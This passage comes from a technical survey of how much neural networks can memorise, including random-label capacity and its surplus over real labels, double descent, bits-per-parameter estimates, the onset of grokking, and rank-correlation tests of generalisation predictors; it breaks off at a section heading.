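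In a problem with two labels, the random-label EMC is roughly the largest sample size at which the functions that training reaches can match any coin-toss labelling. Up to that size, a Rademacher bound on those functions is vacuous. Random-label fit can begin to guarantee something about the generalisation gap only when the sample is larger than that.

### Random labels per parameter

The neural networks that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained fitted far fewer randomly labelled images than they had parameters, although the number they could fit rose roughly in proportion to the parameter count. People often assume that a neural network can fit any labels for as many examples as it has parameters, as a linear regression can if the inputs are linearly independent.

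Song and Ye found a similar straight line for small transformers on random data, with a slope of 0.78 bits per parameter across six widths. One of the image CNNs, with parameters stored in 8 bits each, fitted about a quarter as many random labels as it had parameters. A random label with ten possible values contains 3.3 bits, so this CNN fitted about 0.8 bits per parameter. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the architectures and data are so different.

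Counting labels alone can be misleading, because some labels contain more information than others. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained one-layer transformers on random facts such as "Paris, capital of, France", in which the object is the label. The narrowest network they found that could memorise 49,920 facts had a width of 19 and about 321,000 parameters, or more than six per fact. But each fact required a choice among 16,640 objects, or 14 bits, so the network stored about 2.2 bits per parameter.

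Standard networks also seem to waste parameters. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained a CNN with the subspace method that Lotfi and colleagues used for compression, which adjusts the weights only along randomly chosen directions. When they counted each direction as one parameter, the CNN fit many more examples per parameter than it did with standard training, whether the labels were real or random.

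### Architectures

With real labels, CNNs could fit more images than they had parameters, but MLPs could not. At every size tested, CNNs had a higher EMC than vision transformers and MLPs. Their higher EMC could reflect good generalisation, because a network that has learned what a truck looks like can fit most new trucks without memorising them. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with random labels, where generalisation cannot help, and the architectures ranked in the same order.

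CNNs also generalise better than MLPs on photographs. At equal size, CNNs can fit more random labels than MLPs but have a smaller generalisation gap. This contradicts the simple hypothesis that networks able to fit more random labels generalise worse. The result depends on size, because a very large MLP can fit more random labels than a small CNN and generalise worse, as the hypothesis predicts.

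Part of a CNN's capacity depends on the structure of photographs. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way reduced the number of samples CNNs could fit but did not change the MLPs' capacity. When Gaussian noise replaced the images, CNNs fitted far fewer samples than with photographs and real labels, while MLPs fitted more.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also report that noise inputs raise the capacity of both architectures, presumably compared with randomly labelled photographs. Like Zhang and colleagues, they attribute this to the distance between noise images. Attri and Guth found the opposite for CNNs on CIFAR-10, where images of random pixels required wider networks than randomly labelled photographs did. They trained each network for at most 100 epochs, so some may have been able to fit more data with longer training.

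Architectures outside this study also differ sharply in how well they fit random labels. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) compares MLPs with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. On randomly labelled MNIST digits, wider MLPs approached 100% training accuracy, while Kolmogorov–Arnold networks with overlapping parameter counts stayed below 20%. On a smaller sample, the best Kolmogorov–Arnold network still fell short of a perfect fit, and the difference between the architectures persisted at depths from two to eight hidden layers.

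### Training choices and data

Several changes to the training procedure or the data affected real-label and random-label capacity differently in the experiments of Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues.

| Change | Effect on real-label EMC | Effect on random-label EMC |
|---|---|---|
| SGD or Shampoo in place of full-batch gradient descent | Higher | No clear advantage |
| More classes | Lower | Higher |
| Scaling up by depth in place of width | Higher per parameter | Higher per parameter |
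| Subspace training | Higher per parameter | Higher per parameter |

Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random sample of the training set, fitted more real data than networks trained with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole set for each step. Researchers often describe the randomness of SGD as a form of regularisation, which might be expected to have the opposite effect. SGD's advantage vanished with random labels, so Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suspect that it comes from better generalisation. If so, the optimiser changes how a network generalises without changing its random-label capacity.

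Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after small changes to them. It improved generalisation without reducing capacity, even on random labels. A network trained with SAM can therefore have about the same random-label capacity as one trained with SGD but a different generalisation gap, and random-label capacity cannot explain that difference. Weight decay and label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct label, did reduce capacity.

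Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested the effect of the number of classes by randomly merging CIFAR-100's 100 classes into fewer, larger ones and measuring the EMC of two-layer CNNs. With more classes, real labels became harder to fit and random labels became easier. They argue that with few classes, random labelling forces a network to give the same label to many images that look nothing alike, which goes against its inductive bias.

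These CNNs fitted more random labels as the number of classes grew, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed storage capacity in bits. A random label contains 1 bit with two classes and 6.6 bits with 100, so a network with a fixed capacity should fit fewer random labels when there are more classes. A capacity in bits measured with one number of classes may therefore not apply to another. The surplus also shrinks as the number of classes grows, because the networks fit fewer real labels and more random ones, so surpluses measured on datasets with different numbers of classes cannot be compared directly.

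CNNs fit more data with ReLU units than with tanh or linear ones. When Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues resized images to between 16 and 256 pixels a side, small images were easier to fit than large ones, even though image size did not affect the number of parameters. They name ImageNet-20MS as the source of the images in the text and CIFAR-100 in the caption, so it is unclear which they used.

The depth result conflicts with later work. Basareh and colleagues trained transformers of width 8 with 1 to 16 layers and found that the number of random facts they could memorise grew more slowly than the number of layers. Increasing the width raised the number of memorised facts much faster. The deeper networks typically needed 77% to 91% of the training budget to converge, compared with 51% for one layer, so longer training might have raised their capacity.

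Networks fit tabular datasets, such as those on forest types and household incomes, most easily. Among image datasets, their EMC was highest on MNIST, where they exceed 99% test accuracy, and lowest on ImageNet. Converting every dataset to two classes raised the EMC on images, but it was still higher on the tabular datasets. Real-label capacity therefore partly measures how easy a dataset is.

### The surplus and the generalisation gap

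A made-up search shows how to calculate the surplus. A small CNN trains on samples that grow by 1,000 images at a time. With random labels, it fits 4,000 images and fails all four attempts at 5,000, so its random-label EMC is 4,000. With real labels, it fits 6,000 and fails at 7,000. The surplus is

$$\frac{6{,}000 - 4{,}000}{4{,}000} \times 100\% = 50\%.$$

The step size limits the precision of this figure. The true random-label capacity is between 4,000 and 5,000 images, and the real-label capacity is between 6,000 and 7,000. The surplus could therefore be from 20% (6,000 against 5,000) to 75% (7,000 against 4,000). Smaller steps narrow the range but require more training runs. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues do not report their step size.

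They computed the surplus for CNNs and MLPs of various configurations and compared it with each network's generalisation gap. The Pearson correlation between the two was −0.928 for CNNs and −0.869 for MLPs, so networks that fitted many more real labels than random ones tended to have smaller gaps. A linear fit on the surplus would account for about 86% of the variation in the gap among the CNNs and 76% among the MLPs.

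Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues connect this result to PAC-Bayes theory, because the surplus of correct over random labels that a flexible network can fit is a practical measure of how strongly it favours the correct ones.

### How much data lies behind the correlation

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues do not state how many networks they used to calculate either coefficient, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is. With five independent networks, the 95% confidence interval would be about −0.99 to +0.06 for the MLPs, which includes zero, and −0.99 to −0.25 for the CNNs. With 20 networks, the intervals would be −0.95 to −0.69 for the MLPs and −0.97 to −0.82 for the CNNs. These calculations treat the networks as independent, but versions of one design at different sizes are closely related, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

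The plot that accompanies the coefficients covers only CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images, so the ceiling applies again and no network's EMC can exceed 50,000. A network that could fit 120,000 images with real labels and 40,000 with random ones would have a true surplus of 200%, but on CIFAR-100 it would appear to be 25%.

The networks in the comparison would have to be small to avoid fitting the whole dataset. CNNs fitted more real images than they had parameters on ImageNet-20MS. If they did so on CIFAR-100 too, a CNN with 50,000 parameters could fit all 50,000 training images. The smallest network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had 1.2 million parameters. Even if the correlation is real, it may provide little evidence about networks of ordinary size.

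It is also unclear which training set the researchers used to measure the gap. A small network may be unable to fit all of CIFAR-100, and then its gap is small partly because its training error is high. If each network is instead trained on a sample it can fit, its training error is zero, so the two choices can rank the same networks differently.

### Network size as an alternative explanation

The plot shows the surplus against the number of parameters, so the networks differed in size. Jiang and colleagues warned about settings like size, because size could raise the surplus and shrink the gap even if the two aren't directly linked.

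The standard way to check is to compute a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two quantities are related once the influence of a third has been removed. Write $r_{sg}$ for the correlation between surplus and gap, and $r_{sp}$ and $r_{gp}$ for the correlations of each with size. Then

$$r_{sg \cdot p} = \frac{r_{sg} - r_{sp}\,r_{gp}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{sp}^2)(1 - r_{gp}^2)}}.$$

If network size had a correlation of 0.95 with the surplus and −0.95 with the gap, controlling for size would shrink the reported correlation of −0.928 for CNNs to −0.26. If size were uncorrelated with both, the correlation would stay at −0.928. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues report no partial correlation and no comparison of networks matched for size, so we can't distinguish these cases from their coefficients.

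The comparison between architectures avoids this problem because it holds the number of parameters fixed. CNNs had a larger surplus than MLPs on images and generalised better. This supports the surplus as a predictor of generalisation, but it comes from only one pair of architectures, and CNNs were designed for images. CNNs and MLPs also have separate coefficients, which show that the surplus orders networks within each architecture, but not that a CNN and an MLP with the same surplus would have similar generalisation gaps.

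### Is the finding circular?

The surplus may also predict the gap almost trivially, because generalising well makes the surplus large. A network that generalises well already classifies most new real examples correctly, so when the search adds more of them, the network needs capacity only for the ones it gets wrong. It can therefore fit many more real examples than random ones.

A simple model shows how close this link could be. Suppose that a network can store a fixed number of exceptions to its rule, and that the rule is wrong on a fraction $e$ of new real examples. With $k$ classes, any rule is wrong on a fraction $1 - 1/k$ of randomly labelled examples. The network is full when the exceptions use up its storage, so

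$$e\,C_{\text{real}} = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right) C_{\text{random}}, \qquad \text{surplus} = \left(\frac{1 - 1/k}{e} - 1\right) \times 100\%.$$

For ten classes, the model gives:

| Error on new examples | Surplus |
|---|---|
| 45% | 100% |
| 30% | 200% |
| 15% | 500% |

These networks have zero training error, so their generalisation gap equals their test error. The Pearson correlation between the two columns is −0.96, slightly stronger than the one reported for CNNs. In the model, the surplus is the test error in another form and contains no separate information about the networks' inductive bias, so we should expect a strong correlation if the model is roughly right.

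In real networks, the error on new examples falls as the sample grows, and an exception surrounded by similar examples with the opposite label may take more capacity to store than a random label. These effects would change the size of the surplus, but probably not the direction of the relationship.

The correlation is not true by definition. The nearest-neighbour method and some kernel machines have unlimited capacity for both real and random labels, so they have no surplus, yet they can generalise well. A neural network could in principle also learn a good rule while using as much capacity on each real example as on a random one. The correlation is evidence that the networks in the study do not behave this way.

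This finding describes how networks use their capacity, and it agrees with other evidence that they learn common patterns before memorising exceptions. It is less useful for predicting generalisation, because measuring the surplus requires many training runs on growing samples of labelled data. Anyone with that much labelled data could set aside 10,000 examples, train one network on the rest and measure its test error directly, usually to within a fraction of a percentage point.

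The surplus would be more informative if it predicted something we could not already learn from the network's test error. For example, researchers could measure it on one dataset and use it to rank networks on another, or measure it on small samples to predict the generalisation gap on much larger ones. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Limits and later work

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets may not represent those used in practice, and that 3,000 hours of GPU time limited the number and scale of their experiments. They tested many influences on capacity, but only a few settings for each. They expect other criteria for a perfect fit to give somewhat different counts, and say other architectures might respond differently to the same training choices.

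The paper came out as a preprint in 2024 and seems to have no later published version. ML Anthology lists 29 publications by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and 93 by Micah Goldblum, the paper's co-first authors, but neither list includes it, although both run into 2026. Nobody appears to have replicated the correlation or published a direct criticism of it in 2025 or 2026.

Attri and Guth came closest to a partial replication when they trained networks on CIFAR-10 across a grid of widths and dataset sizes. Their networks also needed more capacity to fit random labels than real ones, but Attri and Guth did not calculate a surplus or relate it to the generalisation gap. Their estimates also depend on the training settings. For real labels, the slope relating required width to dataset size was 0.3 to 0.6 when batch size and learning rate grew with the dataset, and 0.2 to 0.4 when both were fixed.

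Basareh and colleagues test the method harder by building datasets whose structure is known. The first has no structure and contains only random facts. In the second, every relation is symmetric, so "A is a sibling of B" always comes with "B is a sibling of A". In the third, one relation in three follows from the other two, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". A network that learned these rules would have to store only about half of the facts in the second dataset and two thirds in the third. Ignoring the space needed to store the rules, it could therefore fit up to 100% more facts from the second dataset than from the first, and up to 50% more from the third.

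Whether the transformers showed this advantage depended on how carefully Basareh and colleagues tuned the training. When they adjusted only the learning rate and batch size, the structured datasets needed networks just as wide as the random one did. They then also tuned weight decay and the settings of the learning-rate schedule, running 60 trials for each type of schedule and up to 40,000 passes through the data. With 360 or more facts, the structured datasets then needed consistently narrower networks than the random one.

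Tuning also changed how capacity grew with width. With the restricted search, doubling the number of random facts required a network about 1.7 times as wide. With the full search, on larger datasets, it required only about two more units of width, whatever the starting width. Training slowed greatly as networks approached the smallest size that could fit the data, which is where researchers measuring EMC have to decide whether a run has failed.

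Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tuned the same two settings as the restricted search and left out weight decay, although they used a decaying learning rate with SGD. They still found a clear surplus for CNNs on images, so limited tuning does not always hide a surplus, but it could distort its size. If some of their networks were better tuned than others, the better-tuned ones would probably have had both a larger surplus and a smaller generalisation gap, and this would have contributed to the correlation between the two.

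## Random-data capacity and the point where generalisation begins

Capacity may poorly predict the size of the generalisation gap but still indicate where a network's behaviour changes. Researchers have used it to predict where test error peaks as networks or datasets grow, and have tried to use it to predict which networks will fit their training set before learning the rule behind it.

### Double descent

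Classical statistical theory predicts that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows. Small models miss real patterns and large ones fit noise, so the best size lies in between. In double descent, which Mikhail Belkin and three colleagues named in 2018, test error instead peaks near the size at which the model can only just fit its training set, then falls again as the model grows further.

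Fitting a straight line to two points shows why a model that can only just fit its data generalises badly. A line has two parameters, so it can fit any two points with different inputs exactly. Suppose the true value is 0 everywhere and the training inputs are 1 and 1.1. If both labels are correct, the line is flat. If the second label is too high by 0.1, the line has a slope of 1 and predicts 1 for the input 2, so the error there is ten times the error in the label. A model with more than two parameters can fit the same points in many ways, and training may find one that fits the wrong label without changing the predictions elsewhere.

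Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, offered this intuition for deep networks and proposed that the peak depends on the EMC. They left room for some training error, so for a training procedure $T$ on a source of data $D$ it is

$$\text{EMC}_{D,\epsilon}(T) = \max\{\,n : \mathbb{E}_{S \sim D^n}[E_{\text{train}}(T(S))] \le \epsilon\,\},$$

where $S$ is a training set of $n$ examples and $\epsilon$ is the training error they tolerate. They used $\epsilon = 0.1$, so a network that mislabels 5,000 of 50,000 training images still counts as fitting them. According to their hypothesis, raising the EMC lowers test error when it is well below or well above the number of training samples, but may move test error either way when the two are close.

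Training for longer raises the EMC, just as increasing the network's size does, so a large network can pass through the peak in test error while it trains. On CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, the test error of such a network fell, rose as its training error approached zero, and then fell again. Stopping at the first minimum is therefore not always best. It was best for a medium-sized network that could barely fit the training set, because that network's test error did not fall a second time.

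Adding data also moves the peak, because a larger training set needs a larger network to fit it. Some transformers trained to translate German into English had worse test loss with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000, because the extra data brought them closer to the limit of what they could fit.

### Why random labels put the peak in the wrong place

The EMC in this hypothesis is measured on the task's own labels. Random-label capacity can differ greatly from this real-label EMC, and label noise changes only the real-label EMC. In the simple model used above for the surplus, suppose there are ten classes and a network can store 9,000 exceptions to a rule that is right on 90% of new images.

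| Training labels | Share of images that break the rule | Largest sample the network can fit |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 10% | 90,000 |
| 20% wrong, the rest real | about 28% | about 32,000 |
| Random labels | 90% | 10,000 |

With 50,000 images, this network is above the threshold on real labels but below it with 20% label noise. Only a larger network would reach the threshold on the noisy data, so the peak moves towards larger networks. The random-label capacity cannot predict this shift because it is 10,000 in both cases.

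Nakkiran and colleagues saw this shift in their experiments. They concluded that neither Rademacher complexity nor VC dimension can locate the peak, because neither depends on the labels. Neither measure depends on the training procedure either, so they cannot explain a peak that appears as training continues, or one that moves when data augmentation makes the training set harder to fit.

Random-label capacity does predict where test error peaks in one simple case. A linear regression on $d$ fixed random features can fit any labels on up to $d$ examples, and normally cannot exactly fit more than $d$, so its EMC is $d$ for both real and random labels. When Nakkiran and colleagues trained such models on FashionMNIST, test error peaked where the number of images equalled the number of features. Deep networks, however, can fit more examples with real labels than with random ones.

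Label noise also sharpens the peak. For ResNets (CNNs with shortcut connections between layers) trained on CIFAR-10 with the original labels, test error only levelled off near the threshold, but a peak developed as Nakkiran and colleagues added noise. On CIFAR-100, they found a peak even without added noise.

They suspect the cause is a mismatch between the data and what the network can represent, not randomness itself. Suppose a fixed formula changes some of the labels but is too complicated for the network to learn. A perfect classifier would make no errors on these data, but the network would have to memorise the changed labels as it does random ones, and should show the same peak.

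### How far the hypothesis reaches

The hypothesis is hard to refute near the threshold because it allows test error to move in either direction there. Nakkiran and colleagues could not say in advance how wide this region is. They also had no principled way to choose $\epsilon$ and no exact definition of "well below" or "well above".

In most of their settings, the peak disappeared when they stopped training at the best moment. The exception was ResNets on CIFAR-100 without added label noise. This is consistent with the hypothesis, because a network that stops training early never reaches a small training error. Early stopping also limits how often the peak matters. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that early stopping and similar techniques may explain why double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and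 vision transformers improve with size.

Wilson points out that double descent also occurs in linear models. In his account, as a model grows beyond the threshold, the signal spreads over more parameters, so the data determine each one less strongly and the effective number of parameters falls. Larger models then reach a similar training error with solutions that compress better. If so, capacity predicts where test error peaks, but the second fall in error depends on the solution that training finds.

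### Measuring capacity in bits

Morris and colleagues, unlike Nakkiran and colleagues, measured capacity separately from the task. They studied language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. They built training sets from sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries $\log_2 2{,}048 = 11$ bits of information, so a sequence carries 704 bits and $N$ sequences $704N$ bits.

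A model that has learned nothing about a sequence gives it a probability of $2^{-704}$, and one that has memorised it completely gives it a probability of 1. The number of bits that a trained model has memorised is therefore

$$M(N) = 704N + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 p(x_i),$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the probability it gives to training sequence $x_i$. If that probability is $2^{-200}$, the sequence contributes 504 bits. Morris and colleagues trained each model on datasets of increasing size and took the largest value of $M$ as its capacity. This gives credit for partly memorised sequences, which a count of perfectly fitted examples would miss.

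One of their models, with 2 layers, a width of 128 and 667,000 parameters, memorised at most 2.60 million bits of random data, or about 3.9 bits per parameter. That is enough for roughly 3,700 random sequences. Its parameters take up 16 bits each, or 10.7 million bits in all, so the random data filled about a quarter of the storage. Using 32 bits per parameter raised the capacity only to 2.66 million bits.

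Across models with 1 to 8 layers, capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of parameters, and a fitted straight line gave about 3.6 bits per parameter. Individual 16-bit models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues then used the line to predict how much a model would memorise from sequences of other lengths, and the predictions were off by 1.7% on average.

The result is a lower bound, and it depends on training time. Over a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, a model trains on each sequence in a dataset of 8 million about 256 times. On that dataset, a model with about 8 million parameters memorised little more than half as much as it did on the smaller ones. Morris and colleagues expect that longer training would have closed the gap.

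### From memorising text to generalising

Real text contains patterns, so a model may give a high probability to a training passage without having memorised it. Morris and colleagues therefore compared each model with a reference model of the same family that had been trained on much more text. They counted as memorised only the bits that the model saved relative to the reference. If the reference needs 250 bits to encode a passage and the model needs 150, 100 bits count as memorised.

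They trained models on deduplicated web text, again in sequences of 64 tokens. Memorisation, measured against the best reference model, rose with dataset size until it approached the capacity found with random tokens, then fell. Test loss got worse as the dataset neared capacity and improved quickly once the data exceeded it, at around 100,000 sequences, depending on the model's size. Capacity measured on random data thus predicted the dataset size at which test loss began to improve.

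Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that cannot store every passage separately has to share information between passages, and that this leads to generalisation. The improvement in test loss supports this explanation more directly than the fall in measured memorisation does. Their measure counts zero memorisation for any passage that the reference model encodes better than the trained model, so part of the fall may reflect the strength of the reference model rather than the trained model storing less detail.

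A model of 20 million parameters trained beyond its capacity still memorised some passages. The most memorised tended to contain rare words, and 17 of the top 20 included text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. When capacity is short, a model may learn shared patterns for common text but still memorise unusual passages.

Test loss also rose and then fell on random tokens, where there is nothing to generalise. No model can predict a new random sequence with fewer than 704 bits on average, so the fall can only be a return towards guessing after the model had made confident wrong predictions. Some of the improvement on text could have the same cause, and the shape of the curve alone is not enough to distinguish this effect from generalisation.

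### Grokking on modular arithmetic

Morris and colleagues call the start of generalisation "grokking", but the term usually refers to a delay during training, when a network fits its training set first and does well on held-out examples only later. Alethea Power and colleagues described this delay in 2022 in small transformers trained on arithmetic tasks.

Song and Ye studied when generalisation begins using division modulo a prime $p$, where $a/b$ is the number that leaves remainder $a$ when multiplied by $b$ and divided by $p$. With $p = 7$, for example, $3/5 = 2$, because $2 \times 5 = 10$, which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7. They trained two-layer transformers on half of all possible questions for one prime and tested them on the other half. A network can memorise the training answers or learn the rule, but only the rule helps with new questions.

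Small networks learned neither the training set nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones learned the rule without delay, and even larger ones fitted the training set first and generalised later. Song and Ye wanted to predict the size at which this delay begins. They defined this size as that of the smallest network for which all ten runs, each with a different random seed, reached 99% training accuracy before reaching 98% accuracy on the held-out questions.

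### Why capacity alone misses the onset

A natural guess is that grokking starts when a network has just enough capacity to store the table. The training set has $\alpha p(p-1)$ questions, where $\alpha$ is the fraction used for training, and the vocabulary has $p + 2$ tokens, including the signs for division and equality. If the answers were random, they would contain

$$K = \alpha\,p(p-1)\log_2(p+2) \text{ bits}.$$

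For $p = 113$ and $\alpha = 1/2$, there are 6,328 questions and each answer carries about 6.85 bits, so $K$ is about 43,300 bits. At the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured, a network should need about 55,000 parameters to store the table, which corresponds to a width of 38.

Song and Ye fitted a trend to the model sizes at which grokking began for ten primes between 97 and 139. For $p = 113$, the trend gives an onset of about 140,000 parameters, 2.5 times the capacity threshold. The onset also grows faster with $p$ than capacity predicts. Between $p = 97$ and $p = 139$, the information in the table roughly doubles, while the onset roughly triples.

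A network with enough capacity to store a table may not learn to do so in a reasonable time. For $p = 113$, two runs with about 114,000 parameters needed 10,416 and 11,724 epochs to fit random data with as much information as the table. Two runs with 99,000 parameters had not fit such data after 30,000 epochs, although the measured capacity of a network that size is almost twice the information in the table.

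### The race between memorising and learning the rule

Song and Ye measured how many epochs a network takes to reach 99% training accuracy on random data containing as much information as the table, and how many it takes to reach 99% accuracy on held-out division questions. Both times fall as the network grows, but the time to fit random data falls much more steeply. Small networks learn the rule sooner than they could memorise a table, so generalisation is not delayed. Networks larger than the size at which the two times are equal memorise first.

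The first is so steep because it depends exponentially on $f$, the information in the random dataset divided by the network's capacity. The average time was approximately

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.1\,e^{11.1 f} \text{ epochs}.$$

A dataset that takes up 10% of the capacity needs about 37 epochs by this formula, and one that takes up 30% needs about 340. The formula understates the time for nearly full networks, because the averages leave out the 1,076 of 4,400 runs that never finished.

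The crossing point ordered the ten primes almost perfectly by onset. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.988, which for ten items means that one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order. This correlation is limited evidence, because the onset and the capacity threshold both tend to rise with $p$, so either $p$ or the threshold would also correlate highly with the onset. The stronger evidence is that the crossing point still improved the fit to the onsets after Song and Ye had accounted for the prime or for the capacity threshold.

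The crossing point was also too high. The median prediction was about 48% above the observed onset. For $p = 113$, the trends put the sizes in this order:

| Point for $p = 113$ | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Capacity equals the information in the table | about 55,000 |
| Grokking begins | about 140,000 |
| Random data and the rule take equally long | about 210,000 |

At the point where generalisation begins, a network still takes longer to fit random data than to learn the rule, yet it fits the real training questions before it generalises. One likely reason is that random data are an imperfect substitute for those questions. Song and Ye drew all four input tokens at random, including the ones that would be the division and equality signs, and note that datasets with equal information are not necessarily equally hard to fit. A network may also fit real answers faster because it has already learned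 part of the rule.

### Limits of the crossing point

Delays near the onset are very short, so the onset depends on fine details of the definition. At $p = 113$, the smallest delay among ten runs was only 2 or 3 epochs for networks of 138,000 to 155,000 parameters. When Song and Ye required 99% accuracy on both training and held-out questions, the median prediction was about twice the onset instead of 48% above it, and they could determine the onset for only nine primes. When they used the average or median delay across runs instead of the smallest, they could not determine it for any prime.

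The prediction is also not independent of what it predicts, because the time to learn the rule and the delay both come from the same training runs. Song and Ye therefore treat the crossing point as a diagnostic, not a forecast.

There is less evidence from experiments that changed the task or the training. For modular addition and multiplication, the crossing point ranked the onsets for five primes well, with rank correlations of 1.0 and 0.9, but it was about 2.4 times the onset. When Song and Ye varied the strength of weight decay, they could locate both points in only 19 of 42 cases, and the crossing point added no information beyond the prime and the weight decay. When they varied depth, they could locate both points in only 2 of 25 cases.

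They also extended their formulas to larger primes. Above $p \approx 168$, the two times should never be equal and grokking should disappear. At $p = 197$, none of 19 network sizes showed a delay in all ten runs, but at one size eight of the ten runs were delayed. A few networks at $p = 173$, 181 and 191 were delayed in every run, contrary to the formula. Training on a smaller share of the questions brought the onset back at $p = 197$, as the theory predicts, because a smaller table takes less time to memorise.

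### Why bits per parameter differ

Morris and colleagues found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter and Song and Ye found 0.785, although both trained transformers on random tokens. Training choices explain much of the difference. An earlier version of Song and Ye's paper, *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds*, reported 2.16 bits for the same kind of network trained without dropout. The later runs used 20% dropout, as in the rest of the study. This is probably the main reason for the lower figure, because dropout hinders memorisation.

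Song and Ye also used strong weight decay, allowed at most 5,000 epochs, and measured networks with only about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters. Morris and colleagues presented sequences from moderately sized datasets many times more often. Basareh and colleagues report that earlier work on transformers found about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

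The studies also differ in what they count as memorised. Song and Ye scored one answer per sequence, while Morris and colleagues scored all 64 tokens. A network that stores one answer per input must use some of its parameters to distinguish the inputs. With longer answers, it needs fewer of these parameters per stored bit. Neither study isolates this effect.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) shows that a capacity measurement can fail completely. An adapter is a small set of new parameters that researchers add to a trained language model and train while the original weights stay fixed. On the largest datasets, several models had a measured capacity of zero. In one of them, training had reduced the loss on unseen random sequences from 1,068 to about 840 bits per sequence. The adapter had learned the general statistics of random tokens, but it had not reduced the loss on any training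 sequence below 704 bits. Another model's highest measured capacity was 2.00 bits per parameter, and its true capacity may be higher.

Each figure for bits per parameter therefore applies only to the training procedure used to obtain it. For $p = 113$, the capacity threshold would be about 12,000 parameters at 3.64 bits each, 20,000 at 2.16 and 55,000 at 0.785. The capacity prediction is therefore well below the observed onset of generalisation whichever figure is used.

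### Whether the two studies conflict

The claims differ partly because the papers use "grokking" to mean different things. Morris and colleagues fix a network, enlarge its dataset, and ask when test loss starts to improve. Song and Ye instead enlarge the network on a fixed dataset and ask when a delay appears between fitting and generalising. Because these are different questions, both claims can be correct.

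These results conflict if the finding for text is treated as a general law that networks generalise only after their capacity is full. In modular division, networks with more than enough capacity to memorise the whole table still learned the rule, some of them immediately. The Inception network that could fit every random CIFAR-10 label also generalised well when trained on the real labels.

Both studies are compatible with the weaker claim that a network that cannot store its training set can reach a low training loss only by finding shared patterns, if the data contain any. Even a network that can store the set may find those patterns before it memorises the data. Whether it does depends on how quickly training reaches each solution, which in turn depends on the task. For example, an exact rule gives the answer to every division problem, but no rule predicts every word of a web page.

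Morris and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to other datasets, architectures or training setups. Song and Ye tested only small transformers, and because of a coding error, those in their main experiments lacked the intended positional encoding. Neither group compared how fast a language model learns general patterns in text with how fast it memorises an equal amount of random data. That comparison would show whether the relative speed of the two also governs generalisation in language models.

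## Comparing many networks at once

Most of the experiments described so far compare only a few networks. A quantity that predicts the generalisation gap should also rank hundreds or thousands of networks in roughly the right order. The largest studies of this kind test measures closely related to random-label capacity, such as the number of parameters, but researchers who automate network design have ranked thousands of architectures by how fast they fit random labels. In their experiments, architectures that learn random labels more easily tend to do better on real labels.

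### Scoring a predictor

To test a predictor, researchers train many networks on the same dataset with different hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as depth, batch size or dropout). They measure each network's gap on test data. They also give each network a score, calculated without the test data, that should be higher when the gap is larger. Kendall's rank correlation summarises how often the scores and the gaps put two networks in the same order.

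Here are four invented networks:

| Network | Layers | Dropout | Score | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | No | 50 | 24 |
| B | 2 | Yes | 55 | 18 |
| C | 8 | No | 20 | 14 |
| D | 8 | Yes | 25 | 10 |

They form six pairs. A and B both have higher scores and larger gaps than C and D, so four pairs agree. In the other two pairs, A–B and C–D, the network with the higher score has the smaller gap. The coefficient is therefore

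$$\tau = \frac{4 - 2}{6} \approx 0.33.$$

This positive correlation comes entirely from depth. Deep networks have low scores and small gaps, but the score always ranks networks of equal depth in the wrong order. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compute Kendall's coefficient for one hyperparameter at a time, comparing only networks that match in every other setting, and average over the hyperparameters. In the example, the pairs that differ only in depth (A–C and B–D) give +1 and the pairs that differ only in dropout (A–B and C–D) give −1, so the average, which they write as $\Psi$, is 0. In their collection of networks, a score that reflected depth perfectly and was otherwise random would have had a $\tau$ of 0.362 but a $\Psi$ of 0.11.

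Their strictest test uses conditional mutual information. For a pair of networks, let $V_\mu$ record which has the higher score and $V_g$ which has the larger gap. If $S$ is a set of hyperparameters whose values are already known, the normalised information is

$$\hat{I}(S) = \frac{I(V_\mu; V_g \mid S)}{H(V_g \mid S)}.$$

The denominator is the remaining uncertainty about which gap is larger, and the numerator is the part of that uncertainty that the score removes. The result is the lowest value of $\hat{I}(S)$ over all sets of up to two hyperparameters. It is 0 if, for at least one of those sets, the score adds no information beyond the settings, and 1 if the score always determines which gap is larger. The test ignores direction, so a score that ranks every pair backwards would also get 1.

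### Ten thousand convolutional networks

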